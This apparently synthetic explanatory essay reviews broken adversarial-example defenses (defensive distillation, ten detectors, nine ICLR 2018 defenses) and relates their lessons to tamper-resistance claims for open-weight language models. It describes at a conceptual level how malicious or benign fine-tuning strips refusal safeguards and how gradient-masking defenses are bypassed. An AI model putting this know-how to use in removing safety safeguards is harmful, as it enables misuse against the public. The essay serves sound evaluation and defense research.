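# What broken adversarial defenses teach about tamper-resistance claims for open-weight models

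## Adversarial examples, open weights and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard illustration, included in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after someone adds a faint, calculated pattern to it. From about 2015, researchers published many defenses against such inputs, and most failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defenses had been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

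Some developers and researchers have since made the same sort of claim about open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers train these models to have safeguards against misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests. The claim is that a safeguard survives tampering, which is any change a user makes to the model's weights or internal activations. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard holds after tampering that leaves the model useful. How far to believe such a claim depends on what could count as evidence for it, and similar evidence for image defenses repeatedly proved unreliable.

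### One tool, three uses

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called its weights, to turn an input into an output. A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Language models use the same loss, averaged over the successive pieces of a text.

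The gradient of the loss is a list of rates, one for each adjustable number: how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. Gradient descent moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient afresh, and repeats. With weights $\theta$, input $x$, correct answer $y$ and loss $L$, one step of training is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

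where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If it is too low the model learns nothing, and if it is too high training wrecks the model. Chance enters as well. A random seed fixes such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe can end in different places. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained one network five times with different seeds and got a test error of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once.

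Nothing in this procedure requires the adjustable numbers to be weights. To find an adversarial example, an attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and steps uphill. Goodfellow and colleagues did it in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many inputs. If part of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, so with weights of size 0.01 (a figure picked for illustration) and $\epsilon = 0.007$,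 the sum moves by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.03. A model that tolerates random noise can therefore still fail when a change of the same size is chosen to raise its loss. In their experiments with larger values of $\epsilon$, the attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%, on images that people could still read easily, and that of a stronger network on small photographs to 87%.

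*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a more powerful version of the attack that takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the permitted range after each one.

The third use changes the weights again. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far fewer examples. Developers use it for refusal training, in which the model learns from examples of declining harmful requests. In malicious fine-tuning, an attacker runs the same procedure on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change in weights, $\Delta\theta$, that makes the attacker's chosen answers as probable as possible. Safety training had used thousands or millions of data points, but they needed only ten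 examples, for under $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, to make GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction.

Attackers do not need to train all the weights. LoRA, a common technique, uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that have made tampering more accessible.

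### The two attack problems

Side by side, the attack on an input and the attack on weights look like this:

$$\text{Input attack:}\qquad \max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\qquad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$$\text{Weight attack:}\qquad \min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\qquad \text{subject to}\quad U(\theta') \ge \tau$$

In the first line, $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, which is one possible measure of the change's size. In the second, $\theta'$ is the weights after tampering, and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the average loss on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfill them. A low loss means that the model readily produces those answers, so this attacker tries to minimize it. $U$ is utility, a measure of how well the model does ordinary tasks, and $\tau$ is the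 least utility the attacker will accept. The attacker starts from the released weights and has a budget, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) expresses as a maximum number of training steps.

The bound $\epsilon$ ensures that the altered image still shows a panda. Without it, an attacker could paste in a real gibbon, and the classifier would be right to label it one. Weights, by contrast, can move far from their original values, but the attacker needs the model to remain useful. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as unsuccessful if the model produces harmful text but has lost its fluency, coherence or usefulness. Hossain and colleagues set $\tau$ by allowing a relative drop of at most 10% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they removed the limit, they found tampered models that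 scored as harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous.

Defenders need a utility condition too. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. A resistance figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports the model's utility before and after the attack.

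### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can supplement the model's training by filtering requests and answers, checking who its customers are, watching for misuse, and withdrawing the model if necessary. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI reverting an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see their requests or withdraw their copies. If the model ships with a filter, users can choose not to run it, because it is a separate program. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

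That leaves whatever protection the weights themselves contain. Besides refusal training, the main candidate is unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge so that the model can't provide dangerous information even if it becomes willing to help. Researchers often check it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without asking for it directly. Guessing scores 25% on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, so a developer hopes for a score near 25% there and undiminished scores elsewhere. But a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that models often retain supposedly unlearned information in a form that is easy to recover.

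The order of moves also favors the attacker. As Zloczower and colleagues put it, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls every update afterwards. The attacker can choose the data, the learning rate and the number of steps after reading how the defense works. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's weights and knows the defense. The assumption of a white-box attacker is deliberately pessimistic for an image classifier behind a company's interface, but it accurately describes anyone who downloads a published model.

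### Why one success outweighs many failures

A robustness claim covers every attack of a given kind. In the notation above, it means that the maximum in the first problem stays low, or that the minimum in the second stays high. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case for inputs is usually infeasible to compute, so testers run particular attacks and measure how well they work. The same is true for weights. Any damaging perturbation that a tester finds gives a lower bound on the maximum, and any harmful but useful model that a tester produces gives an upper bound on the minimum. These results can show that a defense is weaker than its developers claimed, but not that it is as strong as they claimed.

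Herley (2016) describes the general form of this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. An observer can learn that a system is insecure by seeing it fail, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure, because a system with no known weakness may still have one that nobody has found. Herley mainly criticizes claims that some precaution is *necessary*, since no conceivable observation refutes them. One successful attack, however, refutes the claim that a safeguard is *sufficient* against a stated attacker.

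More ordinary testing does not show whether a system can withstand an adversary. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, while an adversary who searches for a failure may find one quickly.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. Carlini and colleagues say that the cause is very often a correctable mistake in applying the attack. For example, the learning rate may have been wrong or the run too short. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that trying different random seeds was enough to make attacks succeed against two published safeguards. A defense may also block an attack without removing the underlying weakness. In gradient masking, the gradient no longer gives a useful direction, so an attack that follows it fails, although the damaging inputs still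 exist and another method can find them.

A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defense the more likely the attack was to succeed if the weakness was there. The failure of a standard attack with default settings, run by people who hope it will fail, is therefore weak evidence. The failure of an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defense under test, is stronger evidence, and Carlini and colleagues regard the failure of serious adaptive attacks as the only experimental ground for believing in a defense. A certificate, meaning a proved lower bound on what an attacker must do to succeed, doesn't depend on any one attack. But it still rests on assumptions about what the attacker can and cannot do, as Herley observes of formal proofs in general.

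### Robust against whom

Those assumptions make up a threat model, which should state what an attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a defense is either impossible or trivial to refute. The developer can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope if the scope was never stated. But if every attack counts, the defense fails immediately, because someone with unlimited means could ignore the released model and train a new one with no safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude that attacker by assuming that nobody will spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost.

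The stated limits apply to attacks as well. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that needs larger changes may show that the claim has little practical value, but it does not show that the claim is false.

For open-weight models, the most important limit on a tamper-resistance claim is often the attacker's fine-tuning budget. Rosati and colleagues separate strong resistance, where no amount of fine-tuning takes the model past a set level of harmfulness, from weak resistance, where getting there takes at least some number of steps. Strong resistance looks out of reach at present. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering onerous. That is still a respectable claim, which Qi, Wei and colleagues compare to the rating of safes. A TL-15 label certifies that a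 safe holds out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools, and it doesn't cover longer attacks. A claim that a model resists 500 steps of specified kinds of fine-tuning is limited in the same way, and it may well be true even when calling the model "tamper-resistant" without qualification is false.

Tampering doesn't always involve an attacker. Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering, which aims for harmful or unrestricted behavior, from accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model to a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets weakened refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that complied with almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned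 them on 100 benign examples, which raised compliance to as much as 85.7%. In one of their comparisons, a model lost only about 10% of its accuracy on science questions after the same amount of fine-tuning, so a customer who checked only whether the model still worked might notice little change.

Protection against accidents and protection against attackers need different evidence. Qi, Wei and colleagues describe the first as an average-case problem of safety and the second as a worst-case problem of security. For accidents, a fair sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs is a reasonable test, and the average result is informative because customers are not looking for the most damaging setting. Customers will also accept a repair. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and a fixed refusal-style opening to the model's answers could halve the rate of compliance without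 changing the weights. An attacker will leave out the repair, try many settings and keep the most harmful model, so the average over those attempts does not show how harmful that model is. A safeguard that withstands every customer's routine fine-tuning may still fail against the first person who tries to remove it. It could still be worth having if careless customers are the developer's main worry.

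## Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2017: a defense that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation was one of the most promising early defenses against adversarial examples. It barely reduced accuracy and nearly always stopped the attack its designers tried. But it did so without removing the adversarial examples, and simple arithmetic shows how.

### The method and the claim

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

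$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. If two classes have scores that differ by 5, the leading class gets a probability of 99.3% at $T = 1$ but 56% at $T = 20$.

Ordinary distillation is a compression technique, in which a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the technique to seek robustness instead. Their procedure has four steps:

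1. Train a network on labeled images with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run that network on the training images and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than plain labels. The first network might give a badly written 7 a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1, from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected training on these probabilities to make the second network smoother, so that a small change to an image would change the output only a little.

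"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The attack used gradients to find the most influential pixels and changed them by a large amount, altering at most 112 values per image. For each of 100 images, it tried to make the model choose each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on the digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the photographs, and classification accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

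Papernot and colleagues attributed the result to distillation shrinking the gradients by a factor of more than $10^{30}$. The average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Numbers that small are near the limit of what their 32-bit arithmetic could represent, which might have been a warning that the defense was hiding the gradient.

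"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" listed other attacks that it had not tested and described part of its theory as an intuition that needed formal analysis. But it also argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defense could adapt to it.

### Where the gradient went

The theory started from the formula for how fast a probability changes with the input, which contains a factor of $1/T$. If the scores stay fixed, a higher temperature therefore means a smaller gradient. But training changes the scores. A gap of 5 between scores gives 99.3% confidence at a temperature of 1, while the same confidence at 20 requires a gap of 100, and training pushes the network toward that larger gap. Step 4 then removes the division by 20 and leaves the enlarged scores.

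With two classes, a score gap $g$ and a temperature of 1, the probability of the leading class and its gradient are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \nabla_x\, p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x\, g$$

The table follows one image through an ordinary network and through an idealized distilled one whose scores are exactly twenty times larger. The gaps are illustrative.

| | Ordinary network | Scores 20 times larger |
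|---|---|---|
| Gap on the clean image | 5 | 100 |
| Factor $p(1-p)$ | 0.0066 | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| Gap after an adversarial change | −1 | −20 |
| Resulting label | wrong | wrong |

In the right-hand column, softmax has saturated: it returns almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so the computer stores $p$ as exactly 1 and computes $1-p$ as exactly zero. The gradient of the score gap is twenty times larger than before, but it is multiplied by $1-p$, so the result is zero. If every entry of the gradient is zero, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues returns the original image.

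The decision boundary is the set of images on which the two scores are equal. Multiplying a gap of zero by twenty leaves it at zero, so the boundary does not move. An image that crossed it before still crosses it, and the network now assigns an even higher probability to the wrong answer.

A real distilled network is trained separately, so its decision boundary will not exactly match the original network's. Only a working attack can measure whether the new boundary lies farther from ordinary images.

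### The attacks that worked

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) first confirmed that distillation at a temperature of 100 increased the average total size of a network's scores from 5.8 to 482. They then modified the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, restoring the gradient by dividing the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. They also made two minor changes to how the attack chose pixels.

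The repaired attack made the distilled network choose the attacker's target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and had to change more pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it is still hard to see evidence that distillation protected the network.

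*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 19, 2016) tested the single-step attack, which the original paper had listed as still to be tried. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary MNIST network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at a temperature of 100. But the report neither mentioned nor tested the repaired attack. A vanished gradient would also stop the single-step attack, so the result could not show whether the distilled network was robust or saturated.

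The longer reply came in Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their new attacks work on the scores directly and never pass through softmax. To push an image $x'$ toward a target class $t$, the attacker minimizes its distance from the original plus a multiple of

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $\kappa$ is the margin by which the target must win. The factor $p(1-p)$ does not appear. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used a similar loss on image-captioning models, shows that its slope with respect to the target's score is a constant −1 until the target leads by the required margin.

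These attacks found adversarial examples for 100% of images, with and without distillation, under three measures of the size of a change. Distillation did move the boundary somewhat. The average straight-line distance to an adversarial example rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But these distances are still tiny, on a scale where changing one color value from nothing to full counts as 1. Raising the temperature did not help either. When Carlini and Wagner raised it from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the old attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as in the original paper, but the distance the new attack needed showed almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

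An attacker didn't need the new method. The same paper reports that an attack from 2013 fails on distilled networks with its usual loss but works once the attacker divides the scores by the temperature. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) also found that simpler, earlier attacks could get past the defense. But the single-step attack still failed after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

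### The transfer test

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another network trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore make adversarial images using an undefended network's gradients and try them on the defended network. A defense that removes adversarial examples must stop these images too.

Carlini and Wagner tested whether adversarial examples made on an undefended MNIST network would also fool a distilled one. They increased the margin $\kappa$ so that the undefended network misclassified the examples with greater confidence. Nearly all the examples transferred between two ordinary networks once the margin reached about 20. Distillation raised the margin needed to 40, but at that margin all the examples transferred to the distilled network.

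*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by a team that included Papernot and McDaniel themselves, gave the most direct answer to the July 2016 result. The team trained a substitute network on the labels that the distilled network gave to chosen inputs. The single-step attack failed when they computed it on the distilled network, but it succeeded at all three temperatures they tried when they computed it on the substitute. A white-box attacker can do everything that this attacker did, so the direct attack's failure reflected the limits of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

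Papernot and other co-authors drew the general conclusion in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) that a defense will fail against transferred examples if it disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) illustrates this with a classifier that reports only its top label. A tiny change to a picture of an airplane then doesn't change the output, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but the model still mistakes the same images for cats as before. Goodfellow and Papernot describe the gradient masking in defensive distillation as accidental, which seems right. Later researchers found several other ways a defense can spoil gradients.

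By May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel had accepted that attackers could evade the original method. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 in the second network. This time they compared direct attacks with transferred ones and found similar success rates, which was more encouraging than the July 2016 result. However, accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and one of the three attacks still worked at a range of settings. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary.

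*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original numbers, a fall from 95% to under 0.5%, in its entry on the method. They are accurate for the attack used to measure them.

### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly proved so difficult, many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its weights. The third knows how the defender trained it but must build a copy from separate data and hope that attacks on the copy also work on the original.

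Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. One detector recognized 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it recognized 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One scheme trained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs, and it flagged 98.5% of them when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected network itself, they succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than before. Another detector relied on a statistical difference specific to MNIST, where the border pixels are nearly always black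 and typical attacks lighten them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The most instructive case was a detector that runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers disagree. Carlini and Wagner built an attack specifically for it, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They found that it measured disagreement using probabilities instead of scores, which gave gradient descent badly scaled values. They then searched for images that would fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the detector did force the changes to be about five times larger, though still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. But anyone who had stopped after the first attack could have truthfully reported that the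 detector withstood an adaptive attack.

A later theoretical result gives a reason to doubt such claims before anyone attacks the defense. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that a detector robust to changes of a given size can be converted into a classifier robust to changes half that size, although the classifier would be too slow to use. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. The claims were probably too high, since a dozen teams are unlikely to have made such a breakthrough without noticing.

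Carlini and Wagner made several recommendations in 2017, and most of the papers they examined had followed none of them. Researchers should test detectors against the strongest known attacks and show that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it. They should also test on more than MNIST and report how many normal images the detector flags, since a detector with 60% accuracy could be useful or worthless. Finally, they should release their code. The code for seven of the ten detectors was unavailable even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those detectors before attacking them.

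## Nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and the signs of a failed attack

By 2018, anyone proposing a defense against adversarial examples knew it would have to withstand an attacker who understood it. Nine papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, argued that their defenses could, but offered no mathematical proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked all nine in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of the defenses depended on gradients being useless to an attacker. Once the researchers worked around that, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed partly.

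### The selection and the rules

Athalye and colleagues examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two defenses with proofs and one whose designers claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model. They included LID, a method for distinguishing adversarial images from normal ones. Its designers had not intended it as a defense, but they had attacked it themselves and reported that it was hard to evade.

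Each attack stayed within the threat model in the defense's paper, so a successful attack would contradict that paper's claim. For most of the CIFAR-10 defenses, this meant changing no color value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. If the defense used random numbers, the attacker knew their distribution but not the values drawn.

Athalye and colleagues did not accept limits on computing time. They ran attacks for up to 10,000 steps, and they argue that a classifier is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. (Tamper-resistance claims differ here, since they are often claims about the attacker's costs.)

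The table compares the accuracy that each defense's designers reported under attack with the accuracy that remained under the new attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that are much harder to classify than the images in CIFAR-10.

| Defense | What it does | Images | Designers' result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rewrites each color value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
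| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| LID | Flags images by their distance from neighbors | CIFAR-10 | their attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | tested with one-step attacks only | 0.1% (corrected in 2020) |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
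| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the image for a generated lookalike | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another network's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The first seven rows list the defenses with obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues use that term for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, rather than masking that a network happens to learn in training. They found three types, and each needs a different remedy.

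### Shattered gradients: approximate the backward pass

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to get the loss. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies the layers' slopes together in reverse order. If one layer has a slope of zero, or no slope at all, the gradient is lost for everything before it. Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "shattered" if it is missing or wrong for a reason like this.

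Thermometer encoding puts such a layer at the very front of the network. With $l$ levels, it turns a color value $x$ into a row of $l$ entries:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, pixel values of 0.62 and 0.621 both become 1111110000, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the network and the gradient is zero.

The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome layer with a similar function that has a usable slope. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used a ramp:

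$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

Rounding the ramp up to a whole number gives back the original code. (The paper has it rounding down, evidently a slip, since that would make every entry 0.)

Suppose the pixel is 0.62, and the loss responds to the code's entries at rates that add up to +0.2 for the first five and are −0.8 for the sixth. These rates are illustrative. The ramp has a slope of 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the rest, so the approximate gradient is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Because the gradient is negative, the attacker darkens the pixel to raise the loss. Darkening it by 0.031 gives 0.589, which switches the sixth entry from 1 to 0 and raises the loss by about 0.8. The true gradient was zero, so an attacker following it would not have changed the pixel.

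Many other defenses clean the image with some function $g$ before a classifier $f$ sees it. The cleaned image resembles the original, so the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that $g$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

This was enough to defeat JPEG compression, one of the input transformations. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

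"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" tested its defense with its own attack, which searched over the codes directly. The network kept 50% accuracy under this attack, or 80% if it had also been trained against it. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training therefore did worse than adversarial training alone, which achieved 47%. Training against a fairly weak attack had not made the network robust to a stronger one.

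LID is another detector that withstood an adaptive attack only because the attack was flawed. The method measures how far an image is from its nearest neighbors inside the network. Its designers added this measure to their attack's loss, but the attack never succeeded because its gradient accounted only for the image's current neighbors, which change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

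### Stochastic gradients: average over the randomness

A randomized defense computes a slightly different function each time it runs, so the gradient from one run is correct for that run's random choices but may not be useful for the next run.

The randomization defense in the table enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position inside a 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack targeted a small fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier still got 32.8% of images right. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible".

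But an attacker doesn't need to go through every combination. Athalye and colleagues used a method called Expectation over Transformation, which looks for an image that fools the classifier on average over the random transformations $t$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a few random draws at each step give a good enough estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

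Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

They also used averaging against stochastic activation pruning (SAP) and reported that its accuracy fell to 0%. This result was unsound, as the defense's lead author and one of its attackers explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). SAP averages the network's output over many random runs, but the copy attacked in 2018 left this step out. To keep the copy accurate on normal images, Carlini had made it switch off fewer neurons than the designers prescribed, which weakened it.

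Against a correct version of SAP, the averaging attack succeeded less than half the time even after 10,000 steps. Adversarial images made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that the gradients were the problem. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random switching in the forward pass but removed it from the backward pass, which cut SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

So the conclusion about SAP was right, but for two years the published evidence for it came from an attack on a different defense. Carlini accepts sole responsibility and says the odd setting should have been a clue. The error was found only because both teams had released their code. Dhillon and Carlini also caution that BPDA's gradients are wrong by construction and that in many cases it makes an attack worse.

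### Vanishing and exploding gradients: change the variables

Some defenses run a long optimization before they classify an image. An attacker who wants the gradient has to multiply slopes through every step of that optimization, as in an extremely deep network. Over 200 steps, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 each time would shrink it to less than a billionth of its original size, while multiplying it by 1.1 would make it almost 200 million times larger.

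Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image of a digit. The defense searches by gradient descent for the $z$ whose image is closest to the input, then classifies that image. The designers hoped that the generator could not reproduce an adversarial pattern, so the search would remove it.

Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through the search by changing what they optimized. Instead of adjusting the pixels of $x$, they adjusted $z$:

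$$\min_z \; \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original. The second, weighted by $c$, shrinks as the classifier gets closer to misclassifying the generated image. The backward pass now goes through the generator only once. This search found an adversarial image every time, with changes only about 1.5 times as large as those needed against an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial images itself, although the defense depended on it not doing so.

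But those images did not fool the actual Defense-GAN. A perfect search would return each generated image unchanged, but the real search returns a slightly different one, which spoils the attack. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, so they count this defense as only partly broken. Its remaining robustness is strange because it depends on the search working badly. The designers claimed robustness only for MNIST, an easy task.

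PixelDefend also runs each image through a long computation, and its designers had dismissed a gradient attack on the whole system as impractical. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

### Five signs of a failed attack

Some of the original papers contained evidence that their own attacks had failed. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a failed attack, each a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly.

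1. A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack. Taking many steps lets an attacker correct course along the way, so it should work at least as well. If it doesn't, the search has probably got stuck at a point where no small move raises the loss.
2. An attack without access to the model does better than a white-box attack. Someone who has the weights can run any attack that an outsider can. Images transferred from another network cut the accuracy of the 80% version of thermometer encoding to 67%, so the designers' white-box attack was clearly missing something.
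3. An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship. The designers of Defense-GAN set no limit, yet their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.
4. Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random changes are a very inefficient way to search. If 100,000 of them turn up a mistake, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
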